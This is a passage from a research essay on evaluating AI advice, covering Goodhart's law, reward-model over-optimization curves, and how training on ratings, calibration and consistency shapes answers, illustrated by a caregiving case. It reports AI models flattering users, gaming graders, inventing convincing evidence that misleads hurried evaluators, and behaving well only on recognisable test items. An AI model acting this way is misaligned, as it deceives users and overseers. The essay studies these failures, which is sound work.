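Most estimates of these correlations rest on a few dozen models. A partial correlation of 0.42 from ten models has a 95% interval of −0.34 to 0.85, so the wisdom score could be useless or excellent. With 26 models, the interval is 0.03 to 0.70.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the models are independent of one another. Abtahi and colleagues' 35 models come from 12 families, and models in a family share much of their training data and methods. Relative strengths also varied by maker, with the Claude models doing best on monitoring their own reasoning and the GPT-5.4 models on control. A correlation across all 35 models may therefore partly reflect differences between a dozen companies. A researcher can check this by recalculating the correlation within each family, or with one family left out at a time.

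The correlation between wisdom and capability scores also depends on which models are tested. A wisdom score that correlates at 0.9 with capability across old and new models would correlate at only about 0.46 across the newest ones, if their capability varied a quarter as much. The wisdom score would then look distinct from capability, although neither test had changed. The partial correlation with outcomes would stay at about 0.05 because it already controls for capability, which is a good reason to prefer it.

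Answer length can make wisdom scores correlate with capability scores. Capable models often write long answers, and raters may reward length. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.6 with the number of words, then holding length constant lowers their correlation to (0.5 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.22. Setting a word limit for every model avoids the problem if the models keep to it.

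### Uses for a redundant score

A wisdom score can correlate highly with capability and still be useful, because wise judgment uses capability. A model that can't work out that three months without pay would cost the woman about half her savings will give her bad practical advice. Holding capability constant removes this part of wisdom too, so a partial correlation near zero shows that the test adds little information, but the test may still measure wisdom.

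In the invented example, the wisdom score predicts outcomes almost as well as capability does, so the charity could reasonably use it to choose between models if it had nothing else.

A wisdom score can also show when a model's judgment is better or worse than its capability predicts. When wisdom and capability scores correlate at 0.9, a model's wisdom score usually lies within about 0.44 standard deviations of the predicted score. Only about one model in 90 would fall a full standard deviation below the prediction by chance. A developer who saw such a gap in a new model should look for a cause, such as training that made the model flatter users.

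A wisdom score is most informative when capability stays the same. A developer could test one model before and after a change to its training, and if its benchmark results hadn't changed, capability couldn't explain a rise in its wisdom score. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration in this kind of comparison, but they doubt that people will follow a rule limiting it to that use, because once a metric is popular, people compare different models on it.

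A wisdom score that is redundant with general capability can't support a developer's claim to have made a model wiser, as distinct from more capable. Ren and colleagues call the equivalent claim about safety "safetywashing", and they recommend that everyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. The same figure would be useful for any published test of wisdom. They also suggest that researchers focus on faults that persist as models grow, since a more capable model will probably fix the others anyway. By that rule, flattery and the failure to say "I can't tell" deserve more attention than knowledge of what wise people say.

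## Why a proxy drifts from its target once it is optimized

A developer who finds a wisdom score that measures more than general capability will want to raise it, either by choosing the highest-scoring answers or by training a model to write them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens: selecting on noise, leaving the range where the correlation held, acting on a correlate that is not a cause, and gaming by the system being measured. These often occur together but have different remedies.

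### Selecting on noise

Suppose a panel rates 100 answers to the woman in the caregiving case. Each rating is the answer's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality, such as the effect of a rater's mood. The errors average zero and vary as much as quality does. All figures are in standard deviations of true quality.

Because quality and error are independent, their variances add up to 2, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top answer's rating is about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. Half of the variance in the ratings comes from quality, so the chosen answer's true quality is on average half its rating, or about 1.8, and the rest is error. A perfect judge would on average have chosen an answer of quality 2.5.

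Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is the mildest. The best of 10,000 answers would have a rating of about 5.4 and a quality of about 2.7, so the gap widens but quality keeps rising. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect the easiest to beat and illustrates it with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Anyone who knows how noisy the ratings are can discount them, here by halving each one. Halving doesn't change which answer ranks first, but adding raters can. If four people rated each answer and their errors were independent, the chosen answer's quality would rise from 1.8 to 2.2.

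Adding more raters doesn't help when their errors are all in the same direction. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as true quality plus noise plus bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Training can keep raising the part of the score that comes from bias.

### When the correlation itself gives way

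Among ordinary answers to life problems, those that admit some uncertainty are probably better than those that admit none. A model judge trained on such answers could learn that more caveats are better. A model optimized against that judge might eventually hedge every sentence, even safe advice such as asking the county about unpaid leave. The judge would have learned a relationship that holds for up to three caveats and applied it to thirty. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that even a correctly learned relationship can change outside the observed range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

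Answers that contain figures tend to be good, because an adviser who has worked through the woman's budget will both mention sums and make a better plan. But if a developer rewards the figures themselves, the model can supply them without working through the budget. It might invent a statistic, telling her that 73% of carers regret resigning, without improving its plan. Glück similarly doubts that making people more grateful would make them wiser. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on surface features of its answers. The score for those features rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

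Gaming requires a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. If a charity bought whichever chatbot scored highest on a published wisdom test, a company could train its model to repeat phrases from the rubric. A capable model might also learn to game the test without the company intending it. It could recognize test dilemmas by their tidy wording and give careful advice only there, or it could promise things that no rater can check, such as the woman's future peace of mind.

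### The over-optimization curves

Over-optimization means pushing a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while the target stops improving or gets worse. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of a great many answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found human ratings too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model, which scores answers as a human rater would. They had this "gold" model pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models to predict its choices.

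Gao and colleagues then optimized against the proxies in two ways and checked the results with the gold model. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, many small adjustments to the language model make it more likely to write answers that the proxy scores highly.

Both methods move the answers away from those the starting model would have given. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far, and for best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. Let d be the square root of the divergence. The true reward, counted from the starting model's average, closely followed these formulas:

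- Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much true reward early optimization brings, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the optimization method and the proxy.

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), with a reward of α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning has a slope of α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a reward of β times that distance. Its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Beyond the peak, further optimization makes the answers worse, but the developer sees only the proxy's score, which is still rising.

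The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | True quality gained (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 1.71 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

With these values, the best of 10,000 answers is slightly worse than the best of ten.

One question Gao and colleagues used was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored that answer much higher than "A sponge", while the gold model scored it much lower.

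Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence for the formula's shape. They attributed the fall in quality mainly to answers moving outside the range on which the proxy was trained, because well-behaved noise alone would never make quality drop. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to game a proxy deliberately and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

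### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall in quality has held up better than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that trained models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, still rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When that distance was only loosely limited, models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

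Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, true quality follows one of four patterns as optimization increases with best-of-n and similar methods. It rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then recovers.

Developers can also shift the point at which true reward peaks by collecting fresh preferences during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this in k rounds would add βd log k to the true reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated the process with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

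*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested the effect of the amount of preference data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The quality gained at the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the paper's theoretical model, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. A developer with fewer comparisons should therefore stop optimizing earlier. The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth, since a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

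Experienced people have made few comparisons of advice. Gao and colleagues' proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The rankings in Kumar and colleagues' study amount to 1,932 comparisons for each question the raters answered. Newer reward models can probably learn from fewer, but the data from a few such studies would still support only light optimization.

### No true measure to reveal the peak

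In the studies with a gold model, researchers could see the peak because they could score every answer with that model. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing the best n also requires a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, which nobody has for wise judgment.

A gold model is also a proxy, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Of 30,000 answers to the question about holes, the proxy scored one about a pothole highest. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge".

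A developer could use a panel of experienced advisers as the gold standard to find where a cheap model judge starts to depart from the panel. This comparison would not reveal cases where the panel itself judges unwisely.

Measuring how advice affects people's lives would be a better check, but the differences are too small to detect without a very large trial. In the table, the best of 150 answers is 0.17 standard deviations better than the best of ten. If advice that was one standard deviation better improved someone's year by 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would have to detect a difference of about 0.034 standard deviations. By the usual sample-size formula, comparing just these two points on the curve would take more than 13,000 people in each group.

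### Why checkable proxies are not exempt

Calibration, forecasting accuracy and consistency can also drift from the developer's target, wise advice, though they seem safer because no rater's errors enter the score. A Brier score computed from real events accurately measures forecasting however hard a developer trains on it, but some of what makes a good forecaster, such as knowledge of oil markets, is of little use in advising a worried daughter.

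Suppose that half of the variation in forecasting skill comes from abilities that also improve advice, and half from unrelated ones. If a developer picks the best forecaster out of 100 models, the arithmetic is the same as for the 100 answers. The winner is 3.5 units above average in forecasting but only 1.8 in the abilities that matter for advice. Half of its lead is therefore irrelevant to the woman, even though the forecasting score contains no error.

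Training can weaken the link further. Two tests may rank students similarly partly because some students are better at taking tests. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which the two tests agree less, though both are marked as accurately as before. Similarly, a model might forecast well at first because it looks for what it has missed, a habit that would also help the woman. Later gains might come from copying market prices, which would not help her. Its forecasts would still be scored correctly, but the scores would be weaker evidence of good advice.

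### Why moderate optimization usually helps

Developers can still gain from optimizing a proxy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward rose before it fell. In the table, choosing from ten answers brings 83% of the greatest possible gain, and choosing from any number between 50 and 1,000 brings at least 95%. A developer who doesn't know where true reward peaks can therefore stop early and still get most of the gain.

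*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a proxy's errors are independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough, relaxing the limit on how far a model may move from its starting point can raise true quality without bound. If very large errors are more common, a model can reach an enormous proxy score with no gain in quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that in the worst cases the highest-scoring options are negatively correlated with the goal. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that seemed to make few extreme errors, but they concede that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

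Moderate optimization also helps only if the proxy gives better answers higher scores to begin with. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer replies that take their side in their own conflicts, so their ratings may not favor better advice. Choosing the top-rated of ten answers could then make the advice worse from the start. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy among high-quality answers matters more than its average accuracy. For example, a judge that reliably rejects terrible advice may still be unable to tell sound advice from excellent advice.

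A developer can test the start of the curve without knowing where the peak is. She could show a panel pairs of answers to the same question, one picked at random and the other the one that the proxy scored highest out of ten. If the proxy were as good as the one in the table, the high-scoring answer would be better in about 70% of pairs, and about 50 pairs would usually be enough for a panel that judged quality reliably to show it. If the panel preferred the random answers, she shouldn't train on that proxy even lightly.

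## What training on ratings, calibration and consistency does to judgment

Developers already train models on several of the proxies for wise judgment. Researchers have observed some of the effects, and others are predictions based on how the scoring works.

### A reward signal from users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout ended, and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

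OpenAI trains its models to write answers that score well on several reward signals, such as whether the answers are correct, safe and popular with users. One update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in the weights can change which answer training favours. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of two marks out of ten, one for user approval and one for candour. In the caregiving case, the consoling answer gets 9 for approval and 3 for candour, and the practical answer gets 6 and 8. With equal weights, the practical answer wins 7 to 6. With 70% of the weight on approval, the consoling answer wins 7.2 to 6.6.

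OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Its post doesn't describe a version trained without the new thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed.

The review before launch also relied on proxies. Automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification has a whole section on avoiding it.

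*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, explains that users often skip the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and press it after a concrete answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. Users also press it at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common. The practical answer ends by asking whether someone the father already knows could sit with him. Training on thumbs-ups would probably discourage that question, although the plan could depend on the reply.

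### Wrong answers that people accept

The GPT-4o episode had no control group, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test of the effects of training on human approval. The researchers chose tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right, and the model was trained on rewards learned from human judgments. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it. The researchers rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

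| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier.

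When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the reward and not the training method. The models were small and dated from 2023, and raters had only three minutes to check a claim against a passage of several thousand words. More time might have reduced the effect. But a rater of advice often can't check a claim at all. If a chatbot told the woman that the law would keep her post open for a year after she resigned, a rater who knew nothing of employment law might score the answer higher for being specific.

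### How much flattery comes from preference training

Newer studies suggest that preference training is not the only source of flattery. A model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then learns from example answers (fine-tuning), and usually goes through preference training after that. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each stage. The table shows their results averaged over the three families.

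| Share of answers that | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter or avoid challenging a user, mostly in requests for advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Agree with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Abandon a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |

Preference training raised the flattery score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. For advice, most of the rise came from fine-tuning on examples that developers had chosen. So a developer who stopped using ratings would probably still have a flattering model. However, these models have only three to eight billion parameters, and unlike GPT-4o, none learned from users' thumbs-ups.

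It is less clear where the tendency to give in to objections comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained models mostly kept a correct answer when a user only replied that it seemed wrong, while every later version gave in more often. This conflicts with the last row of the table, perhaps because Yang's users also offered arguments and made-up citations.

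Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why preference training can have different effects on different questions. An idealized version of the training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developer optimizes for reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward is one point higher for endorsing it than for correcting it. The share of endorsing answers rises to 40% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. If the reward is instead one point lower for endorsing it, the share falls to 8% at β = 1 and 1% at β = 3.

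Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score answers to factual questions. On 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The reduction can offset the increase, which may be why some studies find a small overall effect, but that average can hide the increase for users who ask the first group of questions.

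Training for tone can also affect accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 when the user had stated a belief. Cheng and colleagues found that warm wording alone did little to sway people, but warmth training seems to change the content of a model's answers as well as their tone.

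### Rewarding calibration

Most training on questions with known answers gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, so the model has no reason to admit that it doesn't know. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier penalty to the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the model is right with probability p, it does best by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². The reward therefore encourages the model both to be right more often and to report its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues found that training with this reward made models much better calibrated with no loss of accuracy.

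Turtel and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on how real events turned out. They reported that it matched the accuracy of much larger models and was better calibrated.

Researchers set the questions used to measure these gains. In a conversation about someone's life, the model also chooses what to make claims about, which makes several failures likely.

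The model could hedge by making claims that are almost certain to be true. If it tells the woman that the next few months will be demanding and is 99% sure, its expected reward is 0.99², or 0.98. If it tells her that her father will manage on three hours of help a day and gives the ward's estimate of 60%, its expected reward is 0.36. Both forecasts are honest, but only the second helps her plan. Training could also teach the model to forecast easy questions, such as whether the county will fill her post if she resigns, and avoid hard ones, such as whether her brother will pay. A developer can prevent this by setting the questions, or by rewarding improvement on a baseline such as the ward's figure.

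A model may also learn to forecast the base rate for everyone. Among patients like the father, 60% manage, so a forecast of 60% for each has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If a model instead tries to tell the patients apart, forecasts 90% or 10%, and is right 70% of the time, its score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. That is worse, although its forecasts contain more information. With forecasts of 70% and 30%, it would score 0.21. The Brier score therefore rewards distinguishing patients once the model's confidence is calibrated, but early in training a model may learn to stop distinguishing them more easily than it learns to correct its confidence.

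Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose the brother would send money 55% of the time if his sister asked, and 2% of the time if she didn't. If the model tells her there is a 55% chance, she asks him, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If it tells her there is a 2% chance, she doesn't ask, and the expected score is 0.02. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but training would favour the discouraging one. A developer could avoid this by scoring forecasts that users never see, or by having the model forecast what will happen if she asks and scoring only the cases where someone asked.

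Training that rewards checkable answers can also coincide with changes in other behaviour. In OLMo 3, one of the model families that Yang and colleagues tested, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. In their other five before-and-after comparisons of this kind of training, agreement changed by between −1.1 and +4.1 points, so the jump may be specific to OLMo 3.

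### Self-knowledge or a cue about the question

A model with well-calibrated confidence might know its own limits, or it might have learned which kinds of question are hard. Liu and colleagues list the effect of calibration training on metacognition as an unresolved question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated it in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right.

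Before training, models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics absent from the training questions. The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it followed output consistency, which is how strongly a model's outputs concentrate on one answer.

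Accuracy and consistency can differ greatly. If a model gives 97% probability to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 on Yax's scale, where 0 means that all options are equally likely and 1 means that only one is possible. On medical questions, one model's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was overconfident on many questions that it reliably got wrong.

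Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a first-person form of metacognition because it depends on the model's own state. They compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outsider who has watched the model answer similar questions, which is close to knowing how hard a question is. Consistency could also partly reflect difficulty, since hard questions probably make most models' answers vary more. A researcher could test this by checking whether one model's confidence predicts another model's mistakes as well as it predicts its own. If it does, the first model has mostly learned about the questions.

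Neither signal reveals a confident mistake on an unfamiliar subject, which is important for advice. If a model has a strong assumption that people can always rebuild a career, it will give the same answer every time and therefore report high confidence. The experiments used factual questions that models answered without reasoning first, and larger models that can reason may do better. But questions about a particular family will usually be further from any calibration data than a new medical topic.

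### Training for consistency

Consistency training uses the model's own answers as the target. Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, collected a model's answer to a plain question, then added a misleading cue, such as the user's guess at the answer, and trained the model to respond as it had without the cue. This greatly reduced the effect of the cue used in training and reduced the effects of other cues by less. Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that sycophancy in newer models was reduced both by this method and by a variant that trains the model's internal activity to be similar with and without the cue.

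The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for questions like the woman's. But if the model's answer to the plain question is wrong, training teaches it to give the same wrong answer whatever the user adds.

Yao and colleagues show how a lower flip rate can mislead. They measured a model's lead, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its preferred answer and that of an alternative, and how much a user's suggestion reduced it. Suppose a model gives staying in the job 73% and resigning 27%, a lead of about 1. A suggestion that lowers the lead by 2 reverses the answer. If training raises the lead to 3, or about 95% against 5%, the same suggestion leaves staying at 73%. The model no longer changes its answer, although the suggestion lowers its lead just as much.

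Ordinary training already has this effect. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, it multiplied the lead by between two and twenty, depending on the model and the questions, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. Firmer answers make a model's mistakes harder to correct, as well as protecting its right answers from bad suggestions. Yet when a user replied that a particular wrong option was the answer, the same models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

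Whether a model should hold firm depends on who knows more about the point in dispute. The model may know employment law better than the woman does, but she knows whether similar jobs come up in her county. A model trained to keep its answer whenever she objects would be right more often about the law but less often about the job market.

Consistency training could also teach a model to ignore relevant details. "I really hope the answer is B" shouldn't affect the answer to a quiz question, but "I really hope to stay in my job" is evidence of what a user values when she asks for advice about her life. A model trained on quiz questions and then released as an adviser might treat her wishes as a bias to resist. Researchers haven't shown that this happens, but they could check by having users reply with a bare objection, a bad argument or a new fact, and seeing whether only the new fact changes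 the advice.

### The caregiving answer under each pressure

The practical answer was for the woman not to resign yet, to ask about unpaid leave, and to ask her brother for money rather than time. The sentences in the table are invented examples of where hard training on each proxy might lead.

| Training pressure | What the answer might become | What the woman loses |
|---|---|---|
| Her own approval | "Wanting to be with him says everything about who you are. Trust that." | The advice to wait, if she was leaning towards resigning |
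| Approval from hurried raters | "The law protects your post for a year, so you can resign safely." | The truth, in a form that a rater is unlikely to check |
| Calibration on claims it chooses | "I'm 99% sure that the coming months will be demanding." | Any plan |
| Accuracy of forecasts she reads | "Your brother almost certainly won't contribute." | The $600 a month she never asks him for |
| Consistency | "I still wouldn't resign yet. Ask for unpaid leave," after she writes that the county has refused it | A plan that fits the new fact |

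### Keeping some measures out of training

A developer can keep a measure out of training and use it only to check the model. OpenAI used expert testers this way, and some of them noticed a problem that its other tests had missed. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the model anyway. It has since promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

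CharacterFlywheel took a milder step. After a failed experiment, it stopped training directly on predicted thumbs-ups and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers. This reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, because the ranking still favours answers that resemble popular ones.

A reserved test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a test for flattery wrongly passes 5% of flattering models. If a developer keeps adjusting and retesting a model, and 20 versions all still flatter, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the errors are independent. To reduce this risk, she would need to replace the test questions or limit how often she used them.

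### Changing the raters

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three collections of human preferences. The measure is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses raters from five countries to study diverse values.

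The gap was much wider when users made claims about morality or relationships that the researchers' grading model labeled invalid. For these claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This suggests that choosing other raters, or asking them differently, could remove much of the reward for flattery. But the collections also contain different questions and answers, so differences between raters may not account for the whole gap.

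Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models learn more flattery when the people who write the questions also rate the answers, because people tend to believe the mistaken claims in their own questions. To test this directly, researchers could have question writers and strangers rate the same answers, then train one model on each set of ratings.

Replacing people with model judges can reintroduce flattery through the scoring instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained one small Llama model with scoring instructions that emphasized these values and another with instructions that played them down. The first agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often after 1,000 training steps. This effect is modest and came from values chosen to produce it. Randomly chosen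 values had effects in both directions.

### Penalties and combinations

Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example where such agreement earned one extra point, a one-point penalty would return the rate of agreement to the original 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in such agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it by training a model. The penalty would also leave the flattery a model had before preference training, which is most of the flattery by Yang's figures.

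A penalty also requires a way to detect agreement, even when it is as indirect as in the consoling answer, and someone to decide whether the belief is false. Nobody can mark "I should resign" as false the way they can mark a wrong date.

Combining proxies helps when they have different faults. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bad answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of bad answers pass both, but if both miss the same answers, 20% pass. Ratings and a model judge trained on those ratings will share many faults. Ratings probably share fewer with a check that retells a dispute from the other person's side, because a model that flatters whoever is asking can earn high ratings but will contradict itself when the other person asks.

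How a developer combines the proxies matters too. With an average, a high mark for approval can make up for a low one for candour, as with the two caregiving answers. If the developer instead required at least 5 out of 10 on both marks, the consoling answer would fail regardless of the weights. But no way of combining the proxies can reveal a fault that none of them detects. An answer that is popular, well calibrated and consistent could still fail to ask what the father wants now.

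### Rating advice after its consequences

Ratings might improve if people gave them after seeing the results of the advice. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with shopping assistants. A customer may rate an assistant highly for assuring her that a television has the feature she wants, then find at home that it doesn't. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but made the advice less useful. The researchers instead had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase, and collected ratings from simulated customers who had seen the result. In a study with real people, assistants trained on these later ratings helped customers choose better and earned higher satisfaction than those trained on immediate ratings.

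A customer finds out within days whether a television has the feature. The woman's results take years and depend partly on luck, so a rater should see many simulated years for each answer, including some in which her father recovers badly.

Simulation could still expose the consoling answer's worst mistake. Accurate simulations of the years after a resignation would usually show the woman looking for a similar post and not finding one, and raters would mark the answer down. But the simulator is also a language model. If its output reflects the same belief that people can always rebuild a career, the simulations will show her finding a new job within months, and raters will approve of the consoling answer.

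A developer can check the simulator by interviewing 100 people who left jobs like the woman's to care for a parent, and asking whether they found a comparable job within a year. If 20 of them had, the true share would probably be between about 13% and 29%, and a simulator in which 60% found one would be plainly wrong.
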